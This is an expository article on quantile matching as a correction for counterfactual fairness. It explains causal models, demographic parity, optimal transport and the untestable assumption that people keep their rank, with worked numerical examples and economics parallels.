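# Quantile matching as a counterfactual fairness correction

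## Background: group differences, causal models and counterfactual fairness

Quantile matching estimates what value a person would have had, such as a test score or an income, if a protected attribute of theirs had been different. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which a decision should not depend. The method finds the person's rank within their own group and takes the value at that rank in another group. Researchers in algorithmic fairness use the result to correct data or predictions, usually to achieve counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's prediction to be the same as it would have been had they belonged to the other group. The calculation is simple, but the claim that its output is a counterfactual needs more support and relies on some ideas from probability and causal modelling.

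### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Suppose a lender trains a predictor on past incomes and repayments, and one group has lower recorded incomes than another. The predictor will reproduce the difference. One remedy, called fairness through unawareness, is to delete the protected attribute from the inputs. US law requires this of credit-scoring models, but it does not guarantee equal treatment because the other inputs contain much of the same information.

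*Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, explains how a classifier trained without the sex column can end up computing essentially the same function as one trained with it. Visits to Pinterest correlate slightly with being female, too slightly to identify anyone's sex, but a browsing history contains many such weak signals, and together they identify sex quite well. The chapter also imagines a start-up that predicts income from a person's genome. Its model would be using ancestry, and removing a few genetic markers would not prevent this.

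*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125, simulates 5,000 people in two groups of about equal size. Each person has a true ability to repay and a proxy, like a ZIP code in a segregated city, that depends on both ability and group. The favourable outcome occurs for 49.9% of one group and 60.4% of the other. A regression on group, ability and proxy gives average predictions 10.5 percentage points apart, which matches the real gap. A regression on the proxy alone gives average predictions 14.7 points apart, so the model without the group attribute exaggerates the difference. If the second model also included ability, it would put far less weight on the proxy and the gap would be narrower, but lenders observe only proxies for true ability to repay.

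### Distributions and ranks

Two functions describe how a value is spread across a group. Write A for the protected attribute and X for the value, say a test score. The cumulative distribution function of group a gives, for any score x, the share of the group at or below it:

Fₐ(x) = P(X ≤ x | A = a)

The vertical bar means "among people with". In a group of five people who scored 48, 55, 61, 70 and 82, three scored 61 or less, so F(61) = 0.6. That share is the within-group rank, or quantile level, of the person who scored 61.

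The quantile function Q maps a share back to a score. Q(p) is the lowest score x for which F(x) is at least p. In the same group, Q(0.6) = 61, and Q(0.5) is also 61 because only two of the five people (0.4) scored 55 or less. With five people, F rises in jumps of 0.2. In a large population with a continuous score and no gaps, F rises smoothly, and F and Q are exact inverses.

A person's rank depends on the group they are compared with. In a second group, with scores of 40, 48, 52, 61 and 75, the person with 61 has rank 0.8. The only calculation in quantile matching is the quantile map, which applies one group's F and then the other group's Q.

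### Causal graphs and structural equations

Nothing so far involves cause and effect, because F and Q only describe groups as they are. A counterfactual is what would have happened to one person if something had been different. To reason about counterfactuals, researchers draw a causal graph, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. No chain of arrows in the graph loops back to its start.

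A small causal graph has three variables: sex (A), years of schooling (M) and income (Y). Arrows run from sex to schooling, from schooling to income, and from sex directly to income. Schooling is a mediator, meaning that the protected attribute affects it and it affects the outcome. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, draw a graph of this kind for COMPAS, a score that judges in Broward County, Florida, have used to gauge whether a defendant will reoffend. Race affects a person's prior criminal record, perhaps because judges have treated the same act more strictly for some races than for others, and the record affects the score. Their graph also includes birthplace as a confounder, a common cause of the attribute and the outcome.

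The arrows show which variables matter to which, but not by how much. Structural equations supply that. Each is a rule that gives a variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. With invented numbers, A = 1 for women and income in thousands, the example might read:

M = 14 − 2A + U₁

Y = 10 + 3M − 4A + U₂

Women in this imaginary economy get two years less schooling than men, and earn 4,000 less than men with the same schooling. The noise terms U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else about a person that affects schooling or income. "Noise" is an unfortunate word, since these terms include talent and diligence as well as luck. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the standard, defines such background factors as those that no observed variable causes.

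### Computing a counterfactual in three steps

Given the equations, one can calculate a counterfactual. Kusner and colleagues use a procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who calls its three steps abduction, action and prediction.

For a woman with 13 years of schooling and an income of 40, abduction means inferring her noise terms from her observed data. The first equation gives 12 years of schooling for a woman with no noise, so her U₁ is 1. The second gives an income of 10 + 39 − 4 = 45 before noise, so her U₂ is −5. Action means changing A from 1 to 0 and keeping her noise terms fixed, because they are specific to her and do not depend on her sex. Prediction means running the equations again, which gives 14 + 1 = 15 years of schooling and an income of 10 + 45 − 5 = 50.

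Of the 10 she gains, 6 come through the extra schooling and 4 come from the direct effect of sex. Changing only the entry for sex and keeping her 13 years of schooling would have given 44, which is the value for a man with a woman's schooling rather than her full counterfactual value.

The calculation gives a single number because one can solve each equation for its noise term. Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026) give the general form in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*. Let X = g₀(U) in group 0 and X = g₁(U) in group 1, where U is the noise term and both functions are invertible. A person in group 0 with value x then has the counterfactual value g₁(g₀⁻¹(x)). Here g₀⁻¹ recovers the person's noise term from x, and g₁ converts that noise term into a value for group 1. They also assume that U is independent of the attribute, so it has the same distribution in both groups. They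 acknowledge that invertibility may seem a strong assumption, but note that it is common in this field.

Abduction often can't recover a single noise value. For example, if the record shows only whether someone finished university, a wide range of noise values fits the entry. Abduction then yields a probability distribution over those values, so the counterfactual is also a distribution.

Some statisticians doubt that it makes sense to talk about the effect of race or sex, because nobody can assign either to a person. Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which may be feasible even though making all of them is not. For example, experiments that swap the names on job applications change the race an employer perceives. The reply seems reasonable, but the analyst still has to specify which changes the set includes.

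### Two definitions of fairness

Write Ŷ for a prediction, X now for all the observed attributes other than A, and Ŷ(A←a′) for the prediction a person would receive if the three steps set their attribute to a′. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every x and a,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. In words: take a person as they are, with their attributes x and their group a. The prediction has the same distribution whether their attribute stays as it is or changes, with everything downstream of the attribute changing too.

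The simplest way to meet the condition is to predict only from things the attribute does not affect. In the schooling example that leaves U₁. (U₂ is no help to someone predicting income, who would need to know the income to work it out.)

A counterfactually fair predictor can treat two applicants with the same score differently. Suppose a score is X = A + U, where A is the applicant's group, either 0 or 1, and U is a noise term. If two applicants both score 10, the one in group 0 has U = 10 and the one in group 1 has U = 9. A predictor that uses only U gives them different predictions but is still counterfactually fair, because the definition compares each person with their own counterfactual, not with other applicants.

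A fair predictor may therefore need the protected attribute as an input. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer who prices by car colour. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who sets prices by regressing accidents on colour alone overcharges members of that race. In a linear version of the example, adding race to the regression removes the unfairness, because the coefficient on race cancels the part of car colour that race caused, so the prediction depends only on aggressiveness.

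They also tested unawareness on survey data covering 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, where the task was to predict first-year grades from an entrance exam and earlier grades. They fitted a model in which race, sex and unobserved knowledge produce all three marks, then used it to generate marks for the students' actual race and for a different one. Predictions from a regression that left out race and sex still shifted when race changed, but less than those from a regression that included them. Changing sex made little difference because the fitted links from sex to the marks were weak. A fair predictor based on inferred knowledge alone was somewhat less accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 0.929, compared with 0.894 for the regression without race and sex. These results assume that the fitted model is true of law students, which the test could not check.

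Demographic parity is the older and simpler requirement. Predictions must have the same distribution in every group:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)

Demographic parity requires groups to have equal acceptance rates for a yes-or-no decision, or the same cumulative distribution function for a numerical score. Anyone with the predictions and group labels can check it without a causal model. COMPAS does not satisfy it. In the data that Stanford MSE 125 analyses, 57.6% of Black defendants and 33.1% of White defendants were scored as medium or high risk, while 52.3% and 39.1%, respectively, were rearrested within two years.

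Parity constrains groups and does not protect individuals. *Classification* describes a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully among applicants from one and carelessly among those from the other. This satisfies parity, yet the carelessly chosen group soon has the worse track record. Kusner and colleagues similarly object to any criterion that equalises only average effects, because strong discrimination against half the people could be cancelled out by strong favour towards the other half.

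Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, prove that a counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies demographic parity if the noise terms are independent of the attribute. A failure of parity is therefore evidence against counterfactual fairness. They also argue for the converse, but that argument depends on letting the analyst choose the causal model.

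### The value nobody observes

In these models, every person has two values, one for each group they might have belonged to, but the data include only the value for their actual group. Collecting more data can't supply the other value, since the same person cannot grow up in both groups. A larger sample improves the estimate of each group's distribution but doesn't determine which value in one distribution goes with which value in the other.

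Two causal models can predict the same data but different counterfactuals. For example, suppose U is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and everyone in group 0 scores U in both models. People in group 1 score 20 + U in the first model and 120 − U in the second. Both models give group 1 scores spread evenly between 20 and 120, so they predict the same data. Even assigning people to groups at random, if that were possible, could not distinguish the models. But someone in group 0 who scored 90 would have scored 110 in group 1 under the first model and 30 under the second.

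The second model looks perverse because the best performers in one group would be the worst in the other. Most people would reject it, probably rightly, but they would be relying on a view about how people and scores work rather than on the data. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit any given data, including experimental data, and they recommend treating the untestable parts of a model as conjectures.

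One response is to report a range instead of a single answer. Rho and colleagues compute the range of a counterfactual quantity across every model that fits both the data and a causal graph. Quantile matching instead gives one number per person by assuming rank preservation, which means that a person would hold the same rank in the other group as they hold in their own.

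## How a rank in one group becomes a value in another

Every quantile map has a reference group, which is the group whose distribution the analyst has chosen to map onto. For a person in group 0, with group 1 as the reference, the map is

T(x) = Q₁(F₀(x))

Some papers write F₁⁻¹ in place of Q₁. In the earlier group of five, with scores of 48, 55, 61, 70 and 82, the person who scored 61 has rank 0.6. In a reference group with scores of 40, 48, 52, 61 and 75, the score at rank 0.6 is 52, so T(61) = 52.

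De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, motivate the calculation with grades. A PhD programme has to choose between applicants from two institutions that mark differently. If the difference comes from the institutions and not from their students, a student in the top 5% at one should have the same chance of admission as a student in the top 5% at the other, whatever their marks. But if one institution has stronger students, quantile matching would erase a real difference.

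Larger groups need a formula for the distribution. Suppose scores in group 0 are normal with a mean of 450 and a standard deviation of 80, and scores in group 1 are normal with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. A score of 530 in group 0 is one standard deviation above the mean, and 84.1% of any normal distribution lies below that point, so the rank is 0.841. One standard deviation above the mean in group 1 is 600, so T(530) = 600. Between two normal distributions the map is a straight line:

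T(x) = 500 + (100/80)(x − 450)

### The quantile map and the mean shift

A simpler correction adds the difference between the group means, here 50 points, to everyone's score, so 530 becomes 580. But 580 has rank 0.788 in group 1, so someone in the top 16% of their own group would be placed in the top 21% of the other.

The two corrections agree at group 0's mean of 450 and differ by one point for every four points of distance from it. At 370, the map gives 400 and the shift gives 420. Below 250, the map lowers scores even though group 0 has the lower average, because group 1's scores are more spread out and its lowest scores are lower. Only about six in a thousand people in group 0 score that low.

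The two agree everywhere only if the gap between the groups, Q₁(p) − Q₀(p), is the same at every rank p. This happens only when one distribution is the other shifted along the scale. In the example, the gap is 50 + 20z, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean, so it would be constant only if the groups had equal standard deviations.

Incomes usually fail this test. Suppose people in group 0 earn 20% less than people in group 1 at every rank, with means of 40,000 and 50,000. The quantile map raises every group 0 income by 25%, so 20,000 becomes 25,000 and 120,000 becomes 150,000. The mean shift adds 10,000 to both, which is too much for the poorer person and too little for the richer one.

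The mean shift can also produce impossible values. Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, study a simulated university whose female applicants score lower on an admissions test, perhaps because they have less access to test preparation. To estimate the score a woman would have had as a man, they take the difference between her score and the women's mean and add it to the men's mean. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing*, object that on a test marked from 0 to 1, with a gap of 0.5 between the means, a woman who scored 0.98 would get a counterfactual score of 1.48. The quantile map can't do this because it returns only values from the reference group's distribution.

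The mean shift is exactly right when every structural equation is linear and adds its noise term. De Lara and Ganassali prove that in such models, changing the protected attribute moves everyone's values by the same amount. The schooling example was of this kind, so every woman would gain two years of schooling and 10,000 in income, which are also the differences between the men's and women's means.

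### What each correction assumes about the noise

Chen and colleagues use both corrections to preprocess data, then train a predictor on the processed values alone. They call the mean shift orthogonalization and the quantile map marginal distribution mapping. Each procedure computes the value a person would have in every group, including their own, and averages these values, weighting each group by its share of the population. With two groups of equal size, a person in group 0 with a value of 530 gets (530 + 580)/2 = 555 from orthogonalization and (530 + 600)/2 = 565 from the mapping.

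Each procedure needs a condition on the structural equation. That equation gives a person's value as f(s, u), where s is their group and u is their noise term.

- Orthogonalization requires an extra unit of noise to change the value by the same amount in every group.
- Marginal distribution mapping requires only that extra noise push the value in the same direction in every group.

Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting predictions are counterfactually fair if the relevant condition holds, in a causal model where the noise terms are independent of the group. If noise has the same effect in every group, a person's distance from their group's mean depends only on their noise term, so it would be the same in any group. If only the direction of the effect is the same in every group, that distance may change, but the order of people does not. For example, if a higher noise term always means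 a higher value, a person whose noise term exceeds that of 84% of people also has a value above 84% of their group, whichever group that is.

The model f = β₀ + β₁s + β₂u meets both conditions because a unit of noise u adds β₂ in every group. With an interaction term β₃su, a unit of noise adds β₂ + β₃s, which varies by group. Orthogonalization then fails, but the mapping still works as long as β₂ + β₃s has the same sign in all groups. The normal scores fit this pattern, since they equal 450 + 80u in group 0 and 500 + 100u in group 1, where u is standard normal. Chen and colleagues also give a loan example with log-normal incomes, whose logarithms are normal. Noise raises income in both races but by different amounts, so only the mapping is valid.

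In the earlier model, people in group 0 score U and people in group 1 score 120 − U. This model meets neither condition, because a higher value of the noise U raises scores in group 0 and lowers them in group 1. The quantile map gives the wrong counterfactual in this case.

Chen and colleagues point out that an analyst who is free to choose the structural equation for a continuous value can define the noise term as the within-group rank. The weaker condition then holds automatically. The analyst can therefore use the mapping for almost any variable, but only by assuming the condition instead of checking it.

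Redefining the noise does not help when a score is continuous up to a maximum that many people reach. Suppose women score U, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and men score U + 0.5, capped at 1. Half of the men then score exactly 1. As women, they would have scored between 0.5 and 1, but the map gives all of them 1 because they share a rank. The map does work from women to men. For example, a woman who scores 0.98 maps to 1, which is what she would have scored as a man.

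### Three distributions to map onto

So far group 1 has been the target, but an analyst can map both groups onto another distribution. The table uses the same normal scores and assumes the groups are the same size. Each row gives the scores of two people with the same rank in their own groups, then the single value both receive under each target.

| Within-group rank | Score in group 0 | Score in group 1 | Target: group 1 | Target: pooled population | Target: averaged quantiles |
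|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.159 | 370 | 400 | 400 | 382 | 385 |
| 0.500 | 450 | 500 | 500 | 472 | 475 |
| 0.841 | 530 | 600 | 600 | 568 | 565 |

In *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) map values onto the distribution of a reference group. In their loan example, a woman who is better educated than 60% of women receives the education level of a man who is better educated than 60% of men. Men keep their own values. The result is easy to explain to an applicant because it shows what her record would have looked like had she been male. The method also treats the men's distribution as the standard, and in the table it raises the population's average score from 475 to 500.

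Rosenblatt and Witter give two short algorithms that use the pooled population as the target. The first, for normal data, calculates how many standard deviations each value is from its group's mean, then converts that number back to a value using the pooled mean and standard deviation. It gives 381, 475 and 569 for the three rows of the table. The second works for distributions of any shape. It takes each person's rank in their group and assigns them the value at the same rank in the pooled population, which gives the pooled column. (The printed code for this algorithm swaps the rank function and its inverse, but the description beside it is clear.) The pooled target keeps the overall distribution unchanged, so the same total number of people pass any given cut-off.

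The pooled target works badly when the groups barely overlap, because it can turn small differences in score into large ones. Suppose one group's scores run evenly from 390 to 410 and an equally large group's run evenly from 590 to 610. Two people in the lower group who score 399 and 401 have ranks of 0.45 and 0.55. Their pooled values are 408 and 592, so a difference of two points becomes a difference of 184.

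Averaging the quantile functions avoids the jump. At each rank, it takes the mean of the groups' values, weighted by group size, and gives these two people 499 and 501. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, prove that this target has the smallest mean squared error of any that satisfies demographic parity, if the original predictions are the best available and have a continuous distribution. This is because everyone at a given rank must receive the same number, and the weighted mean minimizes the weighted squared distance to the groups' values.

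Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the correction with salaries. Suppose a minority candidate would earn 53,000 at market rates, the majority candidate with the same within-group rank would earn 60,000, and the minority is 20% of the population. Both receive 0.2 × 53,000 + 0.8 × 60,000 = 58,600. Paying this pair costs 4,200 more than before, which Chzhen and colleagues describe as the extra money that fairness requires. But the population has four majority candidates for each minority candidate, so four losses of 1,400 offset each gain of 5,600 and total pay does not change.

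An earlier paper, *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), uses the median of the groups' values at each rank instead of the mean, so it minimises total distance rather than squared distance. In its example, which uses invented SAT scores, women have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, while men have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500, each two standard deviations above their group's mean, both end up with 625. The paper also allows partial repair, which moves each person a fraction of the way to the target. For example, moving values of 530 and 600 halfway to a target of 565 would give 547.5 and 582.5, halving the gap.

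How much the choice of target matters depends on the decision. A university that admits the top fifth of corrected scores admits the same people under all three targets in the table, because corrected scores depend only on within-group rank and rise with it. With a fixed cut-off, the target changes how many people pass. Before correction, 10.6% of group 0 and 30.9% of group 1 score above 550. After correction, the share of each group above 550 is 30.9% when scores are mapped onto group 1, 20.7% with the pooled target and 20.2% with the averaged target. The choice also matters if the corrected value is a salary or one of several inputs to a predictor.

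### Order within a group and the least movement

The quantile map never reverses the order of two people in the same group, because a higher value can't have a lower rank and a higher rank can't map to a lower value in the target. If the distributions are continuous and have no gaps, people who started with different values also finish with different values. Rosenblatt and Witter call this property *preserving group ordering* and justify it by arguing that someone who did better than another member of their group under unfair conditions should also do better once those conditions are gone. The map can change the order of people from different groups. For example, someone in group 1 with 550 starts ahead of someone in group 0 with 530 but falls behind when the map raises 530 to 600.

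For a single continuous variable, the map also solves a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Suppose two people in group 0 score 450 and 530, and the values to hand out are 500 and 600. Matching them in order moves the scores by 50 and 70 points, while swapping the two values moves them by 150 and 30. If we measure each move by its squared length, the total is 7,400 for matching in order and 23,400 for the swap.

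*Exact Optimal Transport by Matching* (2026) contains a short proof of the general case. Let a ≤ b be two starting values and c ≤ d two target values, and let h be a convex function, which for a cost means that each further point of movement costs at least as much as the last. Then

h(a − c) + h(b − d) ≤ h(a − d) + h(b − c)

The left side is the total for matching in order, and the right side is the total for crossing. Uncrossing one pair at a time therefore turns any matching into the ordered one without ever raising the total. With squared distance, only the ordered matching has the smallest total. With plain distance, other matchings can tie with it. For example, moving 450 and 460 to 500 and 510 takes 100 points in total whether or not the pair crosses.

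The result carries over from lists of people to continuous distributions, where matching in order means matching equal ranks. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) cautions that when many people share a value, the optimal plan may need to send some of them to one value and some to another, which no function of the original value alone can do.

Optimality is a reason to prefer the quantile map if the aim is to change the data as little as possible, and Plečko and Meinshausen want to keep distortion small. It is weaker support for calling the output a counterfactual, which requires an untestable causal assumption, as De Lara and Ganassali stress. Nothing about schooling or pay implies that a change of sex would move people's values by the smallest total amount. The map gives the right answer if noise acts in the same direction in both groups, whether or not minimizing the total change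 matters.

### Correcting the inputs or the finished score

An analyst can apply the map to a predictor's inputs or to its output. Plečko and Meinshausen, Chen and colleagues, and *Certifying and removing disparate impact* all correct inputs. A lender following Plečko and Meinshausen would adjust a woman's education, then her salary given her education, and train any model it liked on the adjusted records. Correcting inputs lets the lender leave an input unchanged if it considers the group difference in that input acceptable, and it lets an applicant inspect her adjusted record.

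Chzhen and colleagues, and Rosenblatt and Witter, correct the finished score. This requires no retraining, so it works on a model bought from someone else. Estimating the map takes only predictions and group labels, not records of who repaid or graduated. Chzhen and colleagues split each group's predictions into two halves, one for finding ranks and the other for reading off values, and add a tiny random number to each prediction to break ties. The correction is then a lookup in sorted lists. For someone ranked 841 of 1,000 in their own group, the procedure averages the prediction ranked 421 of 500 in the other group with the prediction at the same rank in their own group's other half. Chzhen and colleagues prove that if the smaller group's sample has 10,000 people, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution functions of the two groups' corrected scores will be at most about 0.06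 on average. This holds however poor the original predictor is.

That guarantee concerns demographic parity, which is weaker than counterfactual fairness. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, aim for the stronger standard. They assume a known method for inferring a student's underlying ability from coursework and gender, and their results depend on this assumption. They rank the student's predicted grade only among students of the same gender and ability. The corrected grade is the average, across genders, of the predicted grades at that rank and ability. In their model, a counterfactual student keeps the same ability but has their luck redrawn at random, and they prove that counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity at every level of ability. Since few students have exactly equal ability, they sort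 students into bands. Narrower bands group students of more similar ability but leave fewer students in each. With the best width, their bounds on unfairness and added error roughly halve for every eightfold increase in data.

All these methods can only be used if a person's group is known when the decision is made, because the rank is relative to that group. A US lender that is not allowed to use the protected attribute in its scoring model therefore could not apply them to new applicants.

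Correcting the inputs and correcting the score can rank the same two people differently. Suppose a score is the sum of a test result and points for work experience, and that experience has the same distribution in both groups. In group 0, Ana has 530 on the test and no experience points, and Beth has 450 and 90, so Beth leads by 540 to 530. Mapping the test results onto group 1 turns 530 into 600 and 450 into 500, so Ana now leads by 600 to 590. Mapping the total scores instead would keep Beth ahead, because the map preserves the order of the values it is applied to. The two methods rest on different assumptions about what would have happened to these women in group 1. If both had kept their test ranks and their experience, at least one would have had a different rank on the total.

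## The assumption that a person would keep their rank

The quantile map gives a person's counterfactual value only if they would have held the same rank in the other group. To state this precisely, write X₀ for the value a person would have in group 0 and X₁ for the value the same person would have in group 1. Their ranks are U₀ = F₀(X₀) and U₁ = F₁(X₁). Rank preservation is the condition that, for every person,

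U₀ = U₁

Plečko and Meinshausen call this the quantile preservation assumption and apply it to each structural equation separately. They write the noise term for each variable as a number between 0 and 1, which is a person's rank on that variable among people with the same values of its direct causes. They assume this rank would stay the same if the protected attribute changed.

If the noise terms are independent of the group, we can estimate the distributions of X₀ and X₁ across the population from the data, but not which value of X₀ goes with which value of X₁. Plečko and Meinshausen accept that the assumption is "not testable, not even in principle".

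### A correlation that no data can reveal

Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced counterfactual fairness, works through the problem for normal distributions in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Suppose people's two values are jointly normal. Five numbers then describe the population: a mean and a standard deviation for each group, and the correlation r between people's standardised values (how many standard deviations each value is above or below its group's mean). The group data determine the means and standard deviations but are consistent with any r from −1 to 1.

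In the running example, scores have a mean of 450 and a standard deviation of 80 in group 0, and a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 in group 1. Take a woman in group 0 who scored 530, one standard deviation above her group's mean. Among people with her score, the scores they would have had in group 1 are normal, with

mean = 500 + 100r

standard deviation = 100√(1 − r²)

| Correlation r | Expected score in group 1 | Range containing 95% of such people | Chance of 600 or more |
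|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | exactly 600 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 590 | 505 to 675 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 550 | 380 to 720 | 28% |
| 0 | 500 | 304 to 696 | 16% |
| −1 | 400 | exactly 400 | 0% |

Every row fits the observed scores equally well. The quantile map uses the top row, where r = 1. The bottom row is the perverse case from earlier, which reverses everyone's order, but ruling it out doesn't establish that r = 1. An r of 0.5 also seems reasonable, since people who do well as members of one group would usually do well as members of the other. But the woman with 530 would then have only a 28% chance of reaching the 600 that the map gives her.

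If r is below 1, the map gives values that are too high, on average, for people above their group's mean and too low for people below it. For example, the map gives 400 to someone in group 0 with a score of 370, but with r = 0.5 their expected score in group 1 is 450. These errors cancel across the whole group because the average counterfactual score is 500 whatever r is, so an analyst who checks only group averages won't notice them.

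Silva points out that a structural equation's notation can easily hide the assumption. In X = A + ε, a person has the same noise term in every group, so the difference between their two values is the same for everyone and r is 1. In X = A + ε_A, the noise is drawn separately for each group, so r can be lower. No experiment can tell the two equations apart, but they have different implications for what would have happened to each individual.

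### Reasons for expecting people to keep their rank

Plečko and Meinshausen give several reasons why the assumption might be sensible in work on fairness. One is that the quantile map changes people's values as little as possible, which is weak evidence about counterfactuals, as the previous section explained. The difference between a person's two scores averages 50 points whatever the correlation r is, but its standard deviation is 20 if people keep their rank (r = 1) and 92 if r = 0.5. The share of people who would score lower in group 1 than in group 0 is 0.6% if r = 1 and 29% if r = 0.5.

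The same holds for distributions of any shape. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) gives the standard result that the mean squared gap between two quantile functions is never larger than the mean squared effect on individuals. Assuming that people keep their rank therefore yields the smallest individual effects that the data allow. That may be a reasonable default for repairing a dataset, but it is not a neutral starting point for studying how much sex or race affects people's lives.

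Plečko and Meinshausen also consider two normal distributions that differ only in their means. As the gap between the means shrinks to zero, the distributions become identical, and the quantile map leaves everyone's value unchanged. This seems right if identical distributions mean that the attribute affects nobody. But Dong and Shen (2015), in *Testing for Rank Invariance or Similarity in Program Evaluation*, note that individuals can change rank between two distributions that are the same at every quantile. If an employer favours men in sales and women in accounts to the same degree, the pay of men and women could have the same distribution even though most employees would earn a different amount if they were the other sex.

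Another reason for the assumption is that it keeps people in order. If two people have the same values for every cause of a variable, the one with the higher value of that variable would still have the higher value in the other group. This nearly restates rank preservation, because if everyone keeps their order, they also keep their ranks. The reason is most convincing when a single trait determines the result.

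The most substantial reason for the assumption concerns the noise term, which Plečko and Meinshausen argue need not be random and may stand for unobserved factors. They suggest that many genetic, parenting and societal factors would have been the same if a particular woman had been born male. Rosenblatt and Witter go further and treat the noise terms as features within a person's control, and therefore as a fair basis for decisions. But some of the unobserved factors might well change, because parents and schools may treat sons and daughters differently. A person's rank could also change even if their traits did not, because those traits may count for more in one group than in the other.

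Suppose talent and persistence are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution. In group 0, where good teaching is scarce, both matter equally, so a person's standardised score is (talent + persistence)/√2. In group 1 only talent matters. One student in group 0 has a talent of 1.41 and a persistence of 0, and another has a talent of 0 and a persistence of 1.41. Both score 530, and the map gives both 600. In group 1 the talented student would score 641 and the persistent one 500. r is only 0.71, even though nothing in this example is random and neither student's traits change.

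Finally, Plečko and Meinshausen say it would be hard to argue that a very successful person's rank could fairly be different in the counterfactual world. This is a view about what successful people deserve, and a person might deserve to keep a rank that they would have lost. Of these reasons, only the one about stable traits is evidence about what would have happened to people, and it supports a high r more than it supports r = 1.

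### Rank invariance and rank similarity in economics

Economists encountered the same assumption decades earlier, when they studied the effects of programmes such as job training. An experiment can compare the earnings of people who were offered training with the earnings of people who were not. At each rank p, the difference between the two quantile functions is the quantile treatment effect:

QTE(p) = Q₁(p) − Q₀(p)

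Kjell Doksum and Erich Lehmann developed early versions of the quantile treatment effect (QTE) in 1974. When a protected attribute takes the place of training, the QTE is the gap that the quantile map closes. A QTE of 1,000 dollars at the median means that the median trained worker earns 1,000 dollars more than the median untrained worker, who may be a different kind of person. To conclude that training would raise the median worker's own earnings by that amount, economists need rank invariance, their name for rank preservation. Heckman, Smith and Clements explored the assumption for a training programme in 1997 and found it implausible, according to Dong and Shen.

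Dong and Shen use a thought experiment to show how demanding rank invariance is. A class of students and an exact clone of each student sit the same test. A student and her clone will often get different scores because one of them guesses better or has a better day, so rank invariance fails even though the treatment, being a clone, has no effect on ability. If they could repeat the test indefinitely, however, each student and her clone would have the same distribution of ranks.

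Rank similarity, which Chernozhukov and Hansen introduced in 2005, requires only that people with the same observed characteristics and unobserved traits, such as ability, have the same distribution of ranks with and without the treatment. Luck may move an individual up or down, but the treatment must not systematically raise one kind of person's rank relative to another's. *Instrumental Variable Quantile Regression* (2020) describes this as "expectational rank invariance", meaning that a person's expected rank is the same with and without the treatment, but their actual rank may differ.

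In the running example, suppose that ability and luck each account for half the variance of a standardised score, and that ability carries over between groups but luck does not. Rank similarity then holds exactly, and r is 0.5. The analyst can no longer calculate an individual's score in the other group, but can still estimate an expected effect by averaging the gaps at all the ranks the person might hold. The gap between the groups is 50 + 20z for someone z standard deviations above the mean. A person whose ability is one standard deviation above average has an expected z of 0.71, so the expected effect of moving from group 0 to group 1 is 64 points. This calculation requires knowing the person's ability, which a single score indicates only roughly. If the analyst knew only that a person had scored 530 in group 0, they would expect a score of 550 in group 1, a gain of just 20 points, because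 part of the 530 was probably good luck.

Rank similarity can fail too. *Instrumental Variable Quantile Regression* discusses a workplace savings plan, where people's rank by assets reflects their preference for saving. Some employers match what their staff pay in. If the plan moves workers with generous employers above others who are equally keen to save, their ranks change for a reason other than luck. The paper describes the assumption as reasonable in many settings but "not innocuous".

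Researchers can test rank similarity because it implies that people with the same observed characteristics have the same distribution of ranks with and without the treatment. Suppose workers who left school early have an average rank of 0.35 among the untrained and 0.42 among the trained. Training has then moved them up relative to other workers, so rank similarity is false. Rank invariance is also false, because it is the special case of rank similarity in which luck does not affect rank.

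Dong and Shen applied a test of this kind to data from a large US training programme under the Job Training Partnership Act and strongly rejected rank similarity for both men and women. Men changed rank throughout the earnings distribution, while women did so mainly near the bottom. As a check, Dong and Shen repeated the test with age as the outcome, which training cannot change, and found no violation. They also studied Project STAR, a randomised experiment in which some Tennessee children had smaller classes or a teacher's aide. Both helped boys and so narrowed the gender gap in test scores. Frandsen and Lefgren (2018), in *Testing Rank Similarity*, tested the same class-size data and found that systematic changes in rank can be large enough to matter economically.

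These results count against assuming rank preservation by default, although they do not concern protected attributes. If a training course or a smaller class can change how people rank relative to one another, a lifetime as a member of another sex or race probably would too.

The tests can refute rank similarity but cannot confirm it. If a treatment makes people with identical records swap ranks, the distribution of ranks among them stays the same, so the tests don't detect the swap. Dong and Shen therefore describe their condition as necessary but not sufficient.

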